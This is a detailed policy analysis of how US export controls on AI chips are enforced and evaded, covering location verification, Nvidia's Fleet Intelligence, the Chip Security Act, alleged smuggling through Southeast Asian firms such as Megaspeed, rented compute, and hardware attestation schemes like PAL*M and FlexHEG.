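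The chance of someone extracting a chip's key depends on who is trying. Ansari distinguishes companies, well-funded groups and states, and argues that hardware for enforcing AI rules should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear safeguards do, because no chip can resist every attacker. A reseller in Malaysia probably couldn't extract a key. A state laboratory might, but each key would hide only one chip. Hiding a cluster as large as DePue's estimate for Kimi K3 would mean repeating the extraction thousands of times, unless the attacker found a flaw that exposed many keys at once.

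Disconnecting the chips would be much easier. A training cluster needs fast links between its own chips but can work without the internet, and a chip that never receives the challenge can't answer it. An enforcer would have to treat a missing answer as a warning. Most warnings would have innocent causes, because chips also stop responding when they break or when a technician unplugs a server. But a long silence from 2,000 chips that one company bought together would be worth investigating.

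A successful location check shows that a chip was within some distance of a server at a particular moment, but not who was using the chip or what for. Chips that a Chinese developer rents in Johor will correctly register as being in Johor. If the models that DePue linked to Blackwell came from rented machines, location checks would not have flagged anything.

Learning about the user of rented chips requires asking the company that rents them out. In June 2026, John Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, members of the US House, proposed that American cloud companies verify their customers' identities and determine whether certain foreign customers were training AI models, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026). Ansari considers such identity checks achievable in the near term but notes that a customer refused by one provider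 could spread the work over several others.

The provider can also make a good guess at what a customer is using the chips for. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power consumption and network traffic. They worked across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. Even a correct classification would show only that a customer is training something, which is not enough to identify a published model.

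### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that estimates where its chips are. It announced the tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips' performance across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could also indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

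On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool is free, and Nvidia presented the requirement as a way to combat "possible smuggling and diversion", according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the software uses server telemetry (data that machines send about their own condition) and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

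That is well beyond a laboratory prototype, so it is hard to argue that location software can't run at scale. But it is only about a ninth of the 879,000 AI chips that US records show were approved for China alone. It also gives little evidence of how well the tool would work if the owner were dishonest. The owner controls the machines that send the telemetry, so the delays are more trustworthy, but only if the chip itself signs the replies. Nvidia does not seem to have published error rates or the results of any attempt to fool the software.

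The requirement also has gaps. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date. The requirement applies to neoclouds abroad, so a company that bought servers through a distributor for its own use would apparently not have to install anything. Nvidia enforces it mainly through commercial pressure. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud companies there must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. This gives neoclouds that need to keep buying from Nvidia a reason to comply, but not front companies that plan to buy once and disappear.

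Nvidia would also be checking its own customers and could lose sales by finding problems. It has said that a new head of compliance will report to its board as well as to its chief executive, Jensen Huang (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). This may help, but an outside enforcer would want to see the raw replies, including the failures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tool can track chips for US government audits, and that Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

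### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require some kind of tracking. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Congress' record of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists seven other sponsors, and the eight were split evenly between the parties. The original text, the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Secretary 180 days after the bill became law to require location verification on the chips it covered.

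The sponsors loosened this within months. The July 2025 draft listed location checks, audits, company certificates and any other method the Secretary approved. By late August, a further U.S. House draft (2025) had extended the deadline to a year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, as Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reports.

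Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, compared the committee's version with the original:

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| First security mechanisms | Required within 180 days | Required within one year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
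| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, up to two years after the assessment |

If the March version became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms might not be required until December 2027 and the stronger ones until December 2030. These are the latest dates allowed, and Rehman urges the Commerce Department to move faster. Four years is a long time in an industry where DeepSeek moved from Hopper to Blackwell chips within 16 months.

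The March version also changed what exporters have to achieve. A mechanism must enable "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone illegally to a country of concern, "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible at the time. The Commerce Department would decide which mechanisms were good enough. Its officials could reasonably read the text as requiring signed location checks on every chip that can perform them or, if they thought such checks impractical, as allowing a yearly inventory.

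The duty applies when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It therefore seems not to cover chips already abroad unless they move or change hands. Smugglers also move chips, but they are unlikely to fit a tracking mechanism first.

The reporting rule may be the most useful part for enforcers. The Commerce Department would have to be notified if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, so someone would at least have to explain a long gap in confirmation. The rule would also cover attempts to disable or deceive the mechanism.

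The Chip Security Act could also produce many reports. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would require ten more employees at the Bureau of Industry and Security, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. If 1% of 100,000 chips were reported each month, the bureau would receive 1,000 reports a month, or 100 for each new employee. The cost estimate covers writing rules, processing licences, finding unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress. It does not mention American officials visiting foreign data centres, so that work would presumably fall to exporters and their customers.

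Congress is close to passing some version of the bill. House and Senate leaders have agreed to add it and two other export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December 2026. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's more cautious wording, that he "signaled his support". The final text was not yet out on 4 December, so it was uncertain whether it would include the Chip Security Act, and with which deadlines.

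### Is the technology ready?

The bill's supporters want assurance that chips stay where American companies send them. Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that exporters needed confidence that advanced chips would not "end up in the hands of the Chinese military", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). FDD Action, an advocacy group that lobbied for the bill, says in its *Action Alert* (2026) that the bill requires technical measures to detect and prevent smuggling. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that the technology to carry it out already existed.

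In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the sponsors, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said to him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

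Foster has an interest in the bill's success, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But less than three weeks after his interview, Nvidia announced that it would require location software for a class of customers. That makes his story more believable, at least for a check of which country a chip is in.

The disagreement is partly about which bill each side has in mind. The association's words fit a strict requirement for signed location checks, which nobody appears to have tested publicly against determined smugglers. They fit the March version less well, because the Commerce Department could satisfy it with audits, and companies have long counted their equipment. The sponsors' claim fits the mildest version, for which the technology certainly exists, but that version might catch few smugglers.

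Some opponents want to keep chip tracking out of the defence bill altogether. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) argued for passing the bill without additions that could harm the AI chip industry. But a tracking mandate would create potential customers for part of that industry, such as Lucid Computing, a startup that sells location verification for AI chips. Such companies' assurances that the technology is ready deserve the same caution as the association's warnings that it isn't.

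### The fear of back doors

China's government objects to the tracking itself. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chips it sold there contained back doors, hidden ways for an outsider to access or control a machine. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or remote off-switches, and its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building them in would create weaknesses that hackers and hostile states could exploit. A year later Beijing denounced the plan to put the three export-control bills into the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

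A location check needs much less access than a back door would give. The chip receives a random number and returns a signature, and neither message has to contain the owner's data or a shutdown command. Owners could let outside experts inspect the software involved. But a foreign customer still has to trust that a compulsory program from an American company only checks location, and that the next update won't change this. A flaw in the program could also give attackers a way into every data centre that runs it. Open code and a narrow set of permitted messages would reduce these risks, though probably not enough to satisfy a government that expects the United States to use any access it has.

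The objection would apply more strongly to the law Foster wants next. He told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, which would have to be verified before a chip could connect. Whoever issued the licences could disable a chip by refusing to renew its licence.

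## How have restricted chips reached barred users?

Chinese companies have gained the use of barred chips by smuggling, through foreign firms that allegedly hid their Chinese owners, and by renting. These routes break different rules, and renting often broke none:

| Route | Where the chips end up | What the paperwork hides | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | China | The contents or destination of the shipment | Illegal |
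| Sale to an offshore firm with a hidden Chinese parent | Usually a third country | Who controls the buyer | Needs a US licence since November 2023 |
| Rental from a genuinely foreign owner | A third country | Possibly nothing | Generally legal until November 2026 |

The same company can use more than one route, and US officials suspect that at least one large buyer did.

### Smuggling through intermediaries

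Under the Trump administration, US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations into alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to the Department of Justice (2026). *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 that followed much the same pattern, in which shell companies ordered the chips and false paperwork hid their destination.

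A seizure in Malaysia shows how simple the false paperwork can be. On 15 October 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport intercepted 30 servers worth about $12 million. The sender had declared them as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Malaysia has required a permit for shipments of American AI chips since 2025, but a false label avoids this requirement if nobody inspects the shipment. The servers had come from one Asian country and were bound for another. According to Popular AI's *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (2026), officials have not named either country, the recipient or the maker of the chips. The case is therefore an alleged permit violation and not yet a proven case of smuggling to China.

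The largest US prosecution concerns Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged one of its co-founders with smuggling AI servers to China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that a Bangkok firm called OBON received at least about $2.5 billion worth of servers in the case. The smuggling charge is an allegation, and the account of OBON's role comes from the press.

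Until the United States added a licence requirement for Thailand in November 2026, a server maker could generally ship to a Thai company without American officials approving the buyer, provided it had no reason to think the servers were going on to China. Nvidia was poorly placed to notice a problem. According to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026), its general counsel, Tim Teter, told two House committees on 2 December 2026 that Nvidia typically knows who buys from server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, but may not know those buyers' own customers.

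Electricity demand would have been a better check than the paperwork. Grunewald notes that $2.5 billion worth of servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and that Thailand has only a few hundred. His figure looks about right. At $34,000 per chip, roughly what another large buyer in the region paid, $2.5 billion buys about 74,000 chips, and 100 megawatts allows each of them 1.4 kilowatts. An H100 can draw 0.7 kilowatts before counting the rest of the server and the cooling. OBON would therefore have needed a large share of the country's capacity to run the servers there. This doesn't prove that the servers went to China, but it was a good reason to ask OBON where it planned to run them.

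Even a buyer with Nvidia's endorsement may deserve such questions. Aperia was one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, and its chief executive has pleaded not guilty in Singapore to running a smuggling operation.

### Megaspeed and its owners

Megaspeed is a Singaporean company that rents out Nvidia chips. Grunewald cites Bloomberg's finding that it imported at least 136,000 of them between 2023 and November 2025 for at least $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 per chip. It installed servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

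Exporting the chips to Megaspeed was generally legal if the company was really Singaporean, but required a licence if its ultimate parent was in China. In October 2025 the Office of Senator Cotton (2025) told the Commerce Department in a letter that Megaspeed was a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company it said the Chinese government owned. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. When New York Times reporters visited the Singapore office that year, they found two employees, who said most of the directors were based in China. This evidence doesn't establish who owned Megaspeed, and a lender with a claim on the business can have considerable influence without appearing as an owner in any company register.

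Megaspeed passed Nvidia's checks when it became a customer in 2023. Teter said the review raised no red flags and that he was not personally involved in it. Nvidia also made Megaspeed an official cloud partner, which probably reassured other suppliers.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring for diverted chips turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The following month, American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The Department of Justice then took the lead in the investigation, which is now criminal.

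Nvidia's own inspections produced confusing results. In October 2025, its staff could not finish checking equipment at a Malaysian site. Teter testified that they were told the Malaysian authorities were carrying out their own inspection and wanted the equipment left in place (Evans, 2026, *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales*). In a wider audit late that year, which the US government had requested, Nvidia found about 86,000 chips but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia told officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

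Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more of Megaspeed's warehouses, and Jensen Huang has said that it "counted every one". If inspectors matched the serial numbers, this would be good evidence against large-scale diversion. But Nvidia hasn't said how many chips it found in the warehouses. If most of the missing 50,000 were there, Megaspeed would need to explain why a rental company had left about $1.7 billion worth of chips unused.

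Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to the Taiwanese news report *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026). The company has also announced an inventory audit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. As of mid-November 2026, prosecutors had charged neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia. In early December, *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Justice Department had subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness.

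### What Nvidia's executives told Congress

In 2025, Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 1 December 2026, he testified under oath to the same two House committees. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of them, said afterwards that Huang now agreed that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. The Republican majority's summary, *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026), describes a weaker concession, that Huang had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it.

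On either account, Huang conceded that diversion happens, but not that Megaspeed did it. In his prepared statement, quoted by Gioino (2026) in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, he said that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China "to the best of my knowledge", and that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them. How much weight his statement deserves depends on how hard Nvidia looked for diversion. According to the Republican summary, Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made, or why it stopped selling.

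Accounts also conflict on when Nvidia blocked Megaspeed. The government and an Nvidia spokesperson say it happened in June 2025. Teter could not recall a block in June and said he ordered one in October, after the failed inspection in Malaysia. He testified he told Huang "right away". Huang had said the day before that he learned of it "quite a bit later", as Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026) reports.

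The date matters less if the block was easy to get around. Teter said Nvidia had not automatically told all its server makers about the block and had not told the US government. A server maker with Nvidia chips still in stock could have kept supplying Megaspeed without knowing anything was wrong.

Nvidia's executives knew that Megaspeed was in trouble. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026) describes a 2025 meeting at which Jensen Huang and two senior colleagues discussed a Singaporean investigation of Alice Huang with her and a Megaspeed lawyer. Teter later asked Commerce Department officials about the American investigation, and they replied that it would be "highly unusual" to share information about it. Nvidia says the government never formally warned it about Megaspeed. The Commerce Department can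 send a company a letter requiring a licence for a particular customer, but Nvidia says it received no such letter about Megaspeed.

Responsibility for export compliance inside Nvidia was also unclear. Huang told the committees that Teter was in charge, while Teter said that several departments shared the job and no single executive led it. Teter also acknowledged that Nvidia does not know where all its export-controlled chips are. He said that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. That tolerance might be reasonable for one large data centre, but a smuggler who took 50 chips from each of 40 sites would have 2,000, about as many as DeepSeek declared for V3.

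Lawful exports have also had little follow-up. Teter knew of no checks in China on whether the H200s Nvidia shipped there under licence had stayed with their authorised users. He also said that Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's location software, was not well suited to Hopper chips like the H200.

### How many chips?

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives the best public estimate of chip smuggling through a single country. It compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smugglers disguising servers leaving Malaysia and importers declaring them correctly in China.

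Such a gap can have other causes. Import records often list the country where a product was made, and export records the country it is going to next, so a Malaysian-made server that travels through Singapore can appear in one set of figures and not the other. Import values also tend to include freight, though that could explain only a small part of a sixfold difference. On the other hand, the method misses any server that smugglers disguised at both export and import. The customs category doesn't show which chips the servers contained. At $34,000 per chip, $3.2 billion would buy about 94,000 chips, or fewer if the buyers paid a smuggler's premium.

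Other figures rest on quite different evidence:

| Amount | What it covers | Basis | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $3 billion of servers | Malaysia to China, 2024–25 | Gap in trade records (Juniewicz) | Other causes of the gap |
| At least $7.5 billion, about 240,000 chips | Shipments that Alice Huang allegedly helped arrange | Two people who know her, speaking to The Information (relayed by Grunewald) | Anonymous sources |
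| At least about $2.5 billion of servers | Deliveries to OBON | Bloomberg's reporting (relayed by Grunewald) | How many went on to China |
| Up to about 50,000 chips | Megaspeed's possible diversion | Chips missing from Nvidia's 2025 audit (relayed by Grunewald) | Nvidia says it has since found nearly all of them |

Adding these figures together could count some chips twice. Megaspeed operated in Malaysia, so its chips could be part of the Malaysian gap, and it is unclear how far the shipments attributed to Alice Huang overlap with Megaspeed's purchases. Even so, the amounts are large compared with legal trade. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the US government allowed their sale in December 2025.

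He also estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. This figure helps in judging how well export controls work, but it is a poor measure of smuggling because it includes remote rentals that may have been legal.

### Moonshot and the trouble with rented chips

In July 2026 the US government accused Moonshot AI of buying Blackwell systems and renting time on foreign clouds to help train its models, according to Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. Sending Blackwell systems to Moonshot in China would probably have broken American law, but renting the same chips in Thailand might not have. The Blackwell fingerprint in Kimi K3's weights could have come from either purchased or rented chips. US officials have also accused DeepSeek of using Blackwell chips.

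Chinese financing documents point to a mixture of the two. According to a Bloomberg report that Grunewald cites, the documents describe Moonshot as renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, Moonshot could truthfully say that it owned no such servers, and a search of its purchase records would find nothing.

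When chips are rented out, knowing where they are and who owns them is no longer enough to tell who trains on them. Suppose a Singaporean company buys 2,000 chips, installs them in Johor, Malaysia, and rents them to a developer in Shenzhen. Customs records correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia, the company's accounts correctly list them as its property, and a location check confirms that they haven't moved. The developer's name appears only in the rental contract and the login records, which the Singaporean company keeps. If the contract is with a reseller, even those records may name the wrong customer. Teter said that Nvidia knows much less about who uses its chips once they are rented out.

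The remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is based on where the customer is headquartered as well as where the chip is located. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to bring controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. The rule covers customers from China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. It also takes account of where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Chinese developer can't avoid it just by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

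The rule still depends on someone identifying the parent company. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will serve such customers, but Nvidia's testimony suggests that they often know little. A front company with no visible Chinese parent could pass, as Megaspeed did in 2023. Moolenaar and Gottheimer's June 2026 bill would make American cloud companies do more of the checking. They at least deal with the customer directly, but the bill would not bind a foreign company like Megaspeed in the same way.

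Stricter checks could also drive customers away. During the negotiations over H200 licences, Nvidia reportedly proposed applying some customer-screening rules only to purchases of $1 billion or more. Teter told the committees he could not recall the final threshold, but said closer checks on smaller users might have led cloud companies to reject the terms. At Megaspeed's average price, a cluster as large as the one DeepSeek declared for V3 would cost about $70 million, far below the proposed $1 billion threshold.

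The new licence requirement for Southeast Asia already seems to have disrupted the trade. Morales (2026) reported on 8 December that smugglers were looking for supplies in Europe instead (*Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia*).

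## Can a chip vouch for the work it did?

When a developer in Shenzhen rents chips in Johor, the customs records and location checks can be correct without linking those chips to a model. Attestation could supply that link by having each chip sign a statement about its identity and the software it is running, which an outsider can check. Nvidia's data-centre chips can already do this, and researchers have extended the method to cover a finished model, though so far only on small machines. The method offers limited protection against an owner willing to open the hardware.

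### How a chip signs a report

*Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, describes the basic arrangement. The device signs with a built-in secret key, as in a location check, and its maker issues a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine product.

Nvidia fuses the H100's keys into the chip at manufacture, according to Ansari. At startup, the chip checks that its firmware (the built-in software that controls it) has a valid signature before running it.

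The machine also measures the software it loads, which means computing a hash, a short digest of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and the method is designed to make it practically impossible to create another file with the same hash.

A verifier, such as a customer or regulator, then sends a random number. The chip returns a signed report containing that number and the hashes, and the verifier compares the hashes with those of software it accepts. The Trusted Computing Group points out that a software hash means little unless it is tied to something like an audit. Without one, the verifier knows only that the machine loaded a particular file.

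On an ordinary computer, the operator can measure a program and then alter it. A trusted execution environment makes this much harder. Intel's version, TDX, encrypts the memory of an entire virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), so the operator's other programs can't read it or change it unnoticed. Nvidia's version extends the protection to the GPU and the data moving to and from it.

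### From a signed report to a set of weights

A basic attestation report proves that a genuine H100 was running recognised software when the verifier asked. The report would look the same whether the chip was training a model or sitting idle. To tie the chip to a training job, the protected software has to add hashes of the code, the data, the starting checkpoint and the final weights to the report before the machine signs it.

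Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a system that does most of this on an Intel TDX server with one H100. Suppose a startup claims to have trained a small language model on such a machine in Singapore. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The server starts a virtual machine, and the Intel processor hashes its software. The GPU supplies a signed report of its own.
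2. Whoever requests the record sends a random number and specifies the job.
3. The software hashes the model's design, the training settings and the data as it loads them.
4. The GPU trains the model, and the software hashes the final weights.
5. The processor signs a report that binds the random number and all the hashes together.
6. A verifier checks the signatures, hashes the weights that the startup published, and compares the result with the report.

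The data are the awkward part. Training sets are often too large for protected memory, so the software reads records in random order from an ordinary disk, where the owner could alter them at any time. PAL\*M hashes each record as it arrives and multiplies the hashes together, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime number *q*:

dataset hash = h(record 1) × h(record 2) × h(record 3) × … (mod *q*).

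The order of multiplication doesn't affect the result. If three records had the hashes 3, 5 and 7 and *q* were 11 (the real *q* has 2,048 bits), the product would be 105 and the remainder 6 in any order. But PAL\*M hashes each record together with its position in the dataset, so an owner who swapped two records on the disk would change the result.

The startup's record would cover the four links of its provenance claim unevenly:

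| Link | What the signed record covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is the product its owner names | A genuine chip with its own certified key | Whether somebody has extracted the key |
| Where the chip was and who held it | Which chip it was | Its location, owner and renter |
| The chip ran this job | Hashes of the code, settings and data | Whether the files are what the developer says they are |
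| The job produced these weights | A hash of the final weights | Computing done before the job began |

On the first link, attestation improves on DePue's fingerprint. An H100 and an H800 leave the same pattern in a model's starting values. But each chip has its own key, so Nvidia could tell them apart if it records which key went into which product.

The second link needs other evidence. A timed location check could use the chip's key to show that the chip was near Singapore, but whoever rents out the chip would still have to name the company renting it.

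The fourth link can mislead even when every signature is genuine. The startup could train its model on Blackwell chips abroad, move it to the declared H100, and run the last day of training there. The final weights would match the record. To catch this, a verifier would need the hash of the starting checkpoint and a second record showing how that checkpoint was produced, and so on back to the random starting values. Chantasantitam and colleagues designed their records to form such a chain. Developers would need these chains anyway, because many compress a model's weights before publishing them, and the compressed file has a different hash.

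### What it costs, and on how many chips

Signing and hashing add little time to training. Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, an old model with 124 million weights, in about 6 hours and 40 minutes. Their system added about three seconds when the data fitted in protected memory, and 24 minutes, or just under 6%, when the software had to read the data from disk. Fine-tuning three larger models, with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights, took at most 2.3% longer. These figures exclude any slowdown from the trusted execution environment itself, because the comparison runs also used one.

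Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, measured how much the protection slows training on a server with eight B200s in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Turning it on lengthened a training step for a 41-billion-weight model from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, or 13%. For a second model, which uses only some of its weights at a time, the increase was 11%. Encrypting the traffic between GPUs caused the delay, while the arithmetic ran as fast as before. Training with 8-bit numbers, which developers use to save time, took 24% longer with the protection on.

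At 13%, the protection would have added about $725,000 to the $5.576 million DeepSeek reported for V3. Developers' willingness to accept this depends on what they get for it. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) guess that a rise in cost becomes a significant burden at 1–2% in ordinary use, at 5% if regulations require it, and at 20% with high-level support.

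EQTY Lab, a startup, already sells a product of this kind. It announced its Verifiable Compute software with Intel and Nvidia in December 2024, in a press release reproduced in AIwire's *EQTY Lab, Intel, and NVIDIA Introduce Verifiable Compute AI Framework* (2024). Morrison, an employee, later presented a demonstration at an event run by FAR.AI, a research organisation. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, she said the company had produced a record for MindEye 2, a model that uses brain scans to reconstruct images people have seen. She said the record showed which data the developers had used to train the model, and that the computation ran on Intel and Nvidia chips in North Carolina. An auditor could check the record, she said, without seeing the data or repeating the work. She put the computing overhead at 10%.

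All of this is the company's own account. Morrison did not say how many chips were involved or how the record showed they were in North Carolina. A key identifies a chip, not its location, so the location presumably came from the operator or a separate check.

Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated attestation for a training run on a frontier-sized cluster. The GPT-2 run used about seven GPU hours, and DeepSeek reported about 400,000 times as many for V3. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across several machines to future work, including what to do when one of the machines is corrupt.

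The protected mode can also slow transfers between servers. It blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, Asad and Grunseid explain, so data for another server must go through the processors at both ends. That encrypted path handled about 10 gigabytes a second in their tests, while modern network cards can handle up to 100. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across servers, so the 10–13% figure may be far too low for a large cluster.

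Nvidia claims that its Vera Rubin platform extends the protection across a full rack of 72 GPUs. *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (CRN Asia, January 2026) reported that Nvidia's partners would begin offering the racks in the second half of the year. A cluster the size of DeepSeek's would need 29 of them. Two Nvidia engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), advertised a conference talk in June on a solution for several servers. They listed binding dozens of GPUs, processors and switches into one trusted system as an open problem. Without that binding, an attacker could substitute a component or pass off another machine's reply as coming from the declared one.

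### When the owner is the adversary

Cloud companies adopted trusted execution environments to reassure customers who rent their machines. Those customers worry that the cloud company's staff or another tenant might read their data, mostly through software. With a provenance claim, the threat is the company making the claim, which may own the chips, may gain by lying, and can physically attack the hardware in a laboratory. Chantasantitam and colleagues put such physical attacks outside the scope of their design, and Asad and Grunseid tested only speed.

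Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated commercial protections of this kind. Petrie and Aarne conclude that attestation by existing chips is probably not secure against a sophisticated owner, but may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. That distinction seems reasonable, because a company would have to trust its engineers to keep quiet about a crime, while a government evading a treaty could classify the work.

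One reply is to make tampering visible by sealing servers and filming them around the clock, as inspectors do with nuclear material. Attackers have probably learned to open some older seals without leaving a trace, but doing this on thousands of servers in a working data hall would be much harder.

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. An owner who wants to falsify the records of a large run has to tamper with many chips, because each one signs with a different key. Suppose the owner has altered 5% of a 2,048-chip cluster. If inspectors pick 60 chips at random, the chance that they find at least one altered chip is

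1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

If the owner has altered only 1%, the chance drops to about 45%. Both figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a check that doesn't rely on keys inside the chips. Splitters on the optical cables would copy all traffic entering and leaving a cluster, and a separate device would store hashes of it. An auditor could later demand the original data behind any hash, and a secure facility would examine the data without revealing it. An owner who had stolen a chip's key could still sign a false record, but the record would have to match hashes taken months earlier.

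This design exists only on paper, though Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Monitoring at the edge of a cluster also can't identify the chips inside it. Baker and colleagues consider taps closer to the chips, which would log random samples of what each server or chip sends and receives. They think tapping the connections between individual chips would be very difficult, while taps further out would be easier to install but show less.

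### FlexHEG: receipts for computation

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding hardware designed from the start for an untrusted owner. The design, called FlexHEG, would put each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second, much simpler chip called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions for the AI chip would pass through this second chip, and breaking into the enclosure would wipe the guarantee processor's secret key.

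They want the design to be open source. Ordinary attestation requires everyone to trust Intel and Nvidia to certify only genuine keys, which the Chinese government is unlikely to do. It could inspect an open design for back doors, then take apart a random sample of the finished chips to check that they match it.

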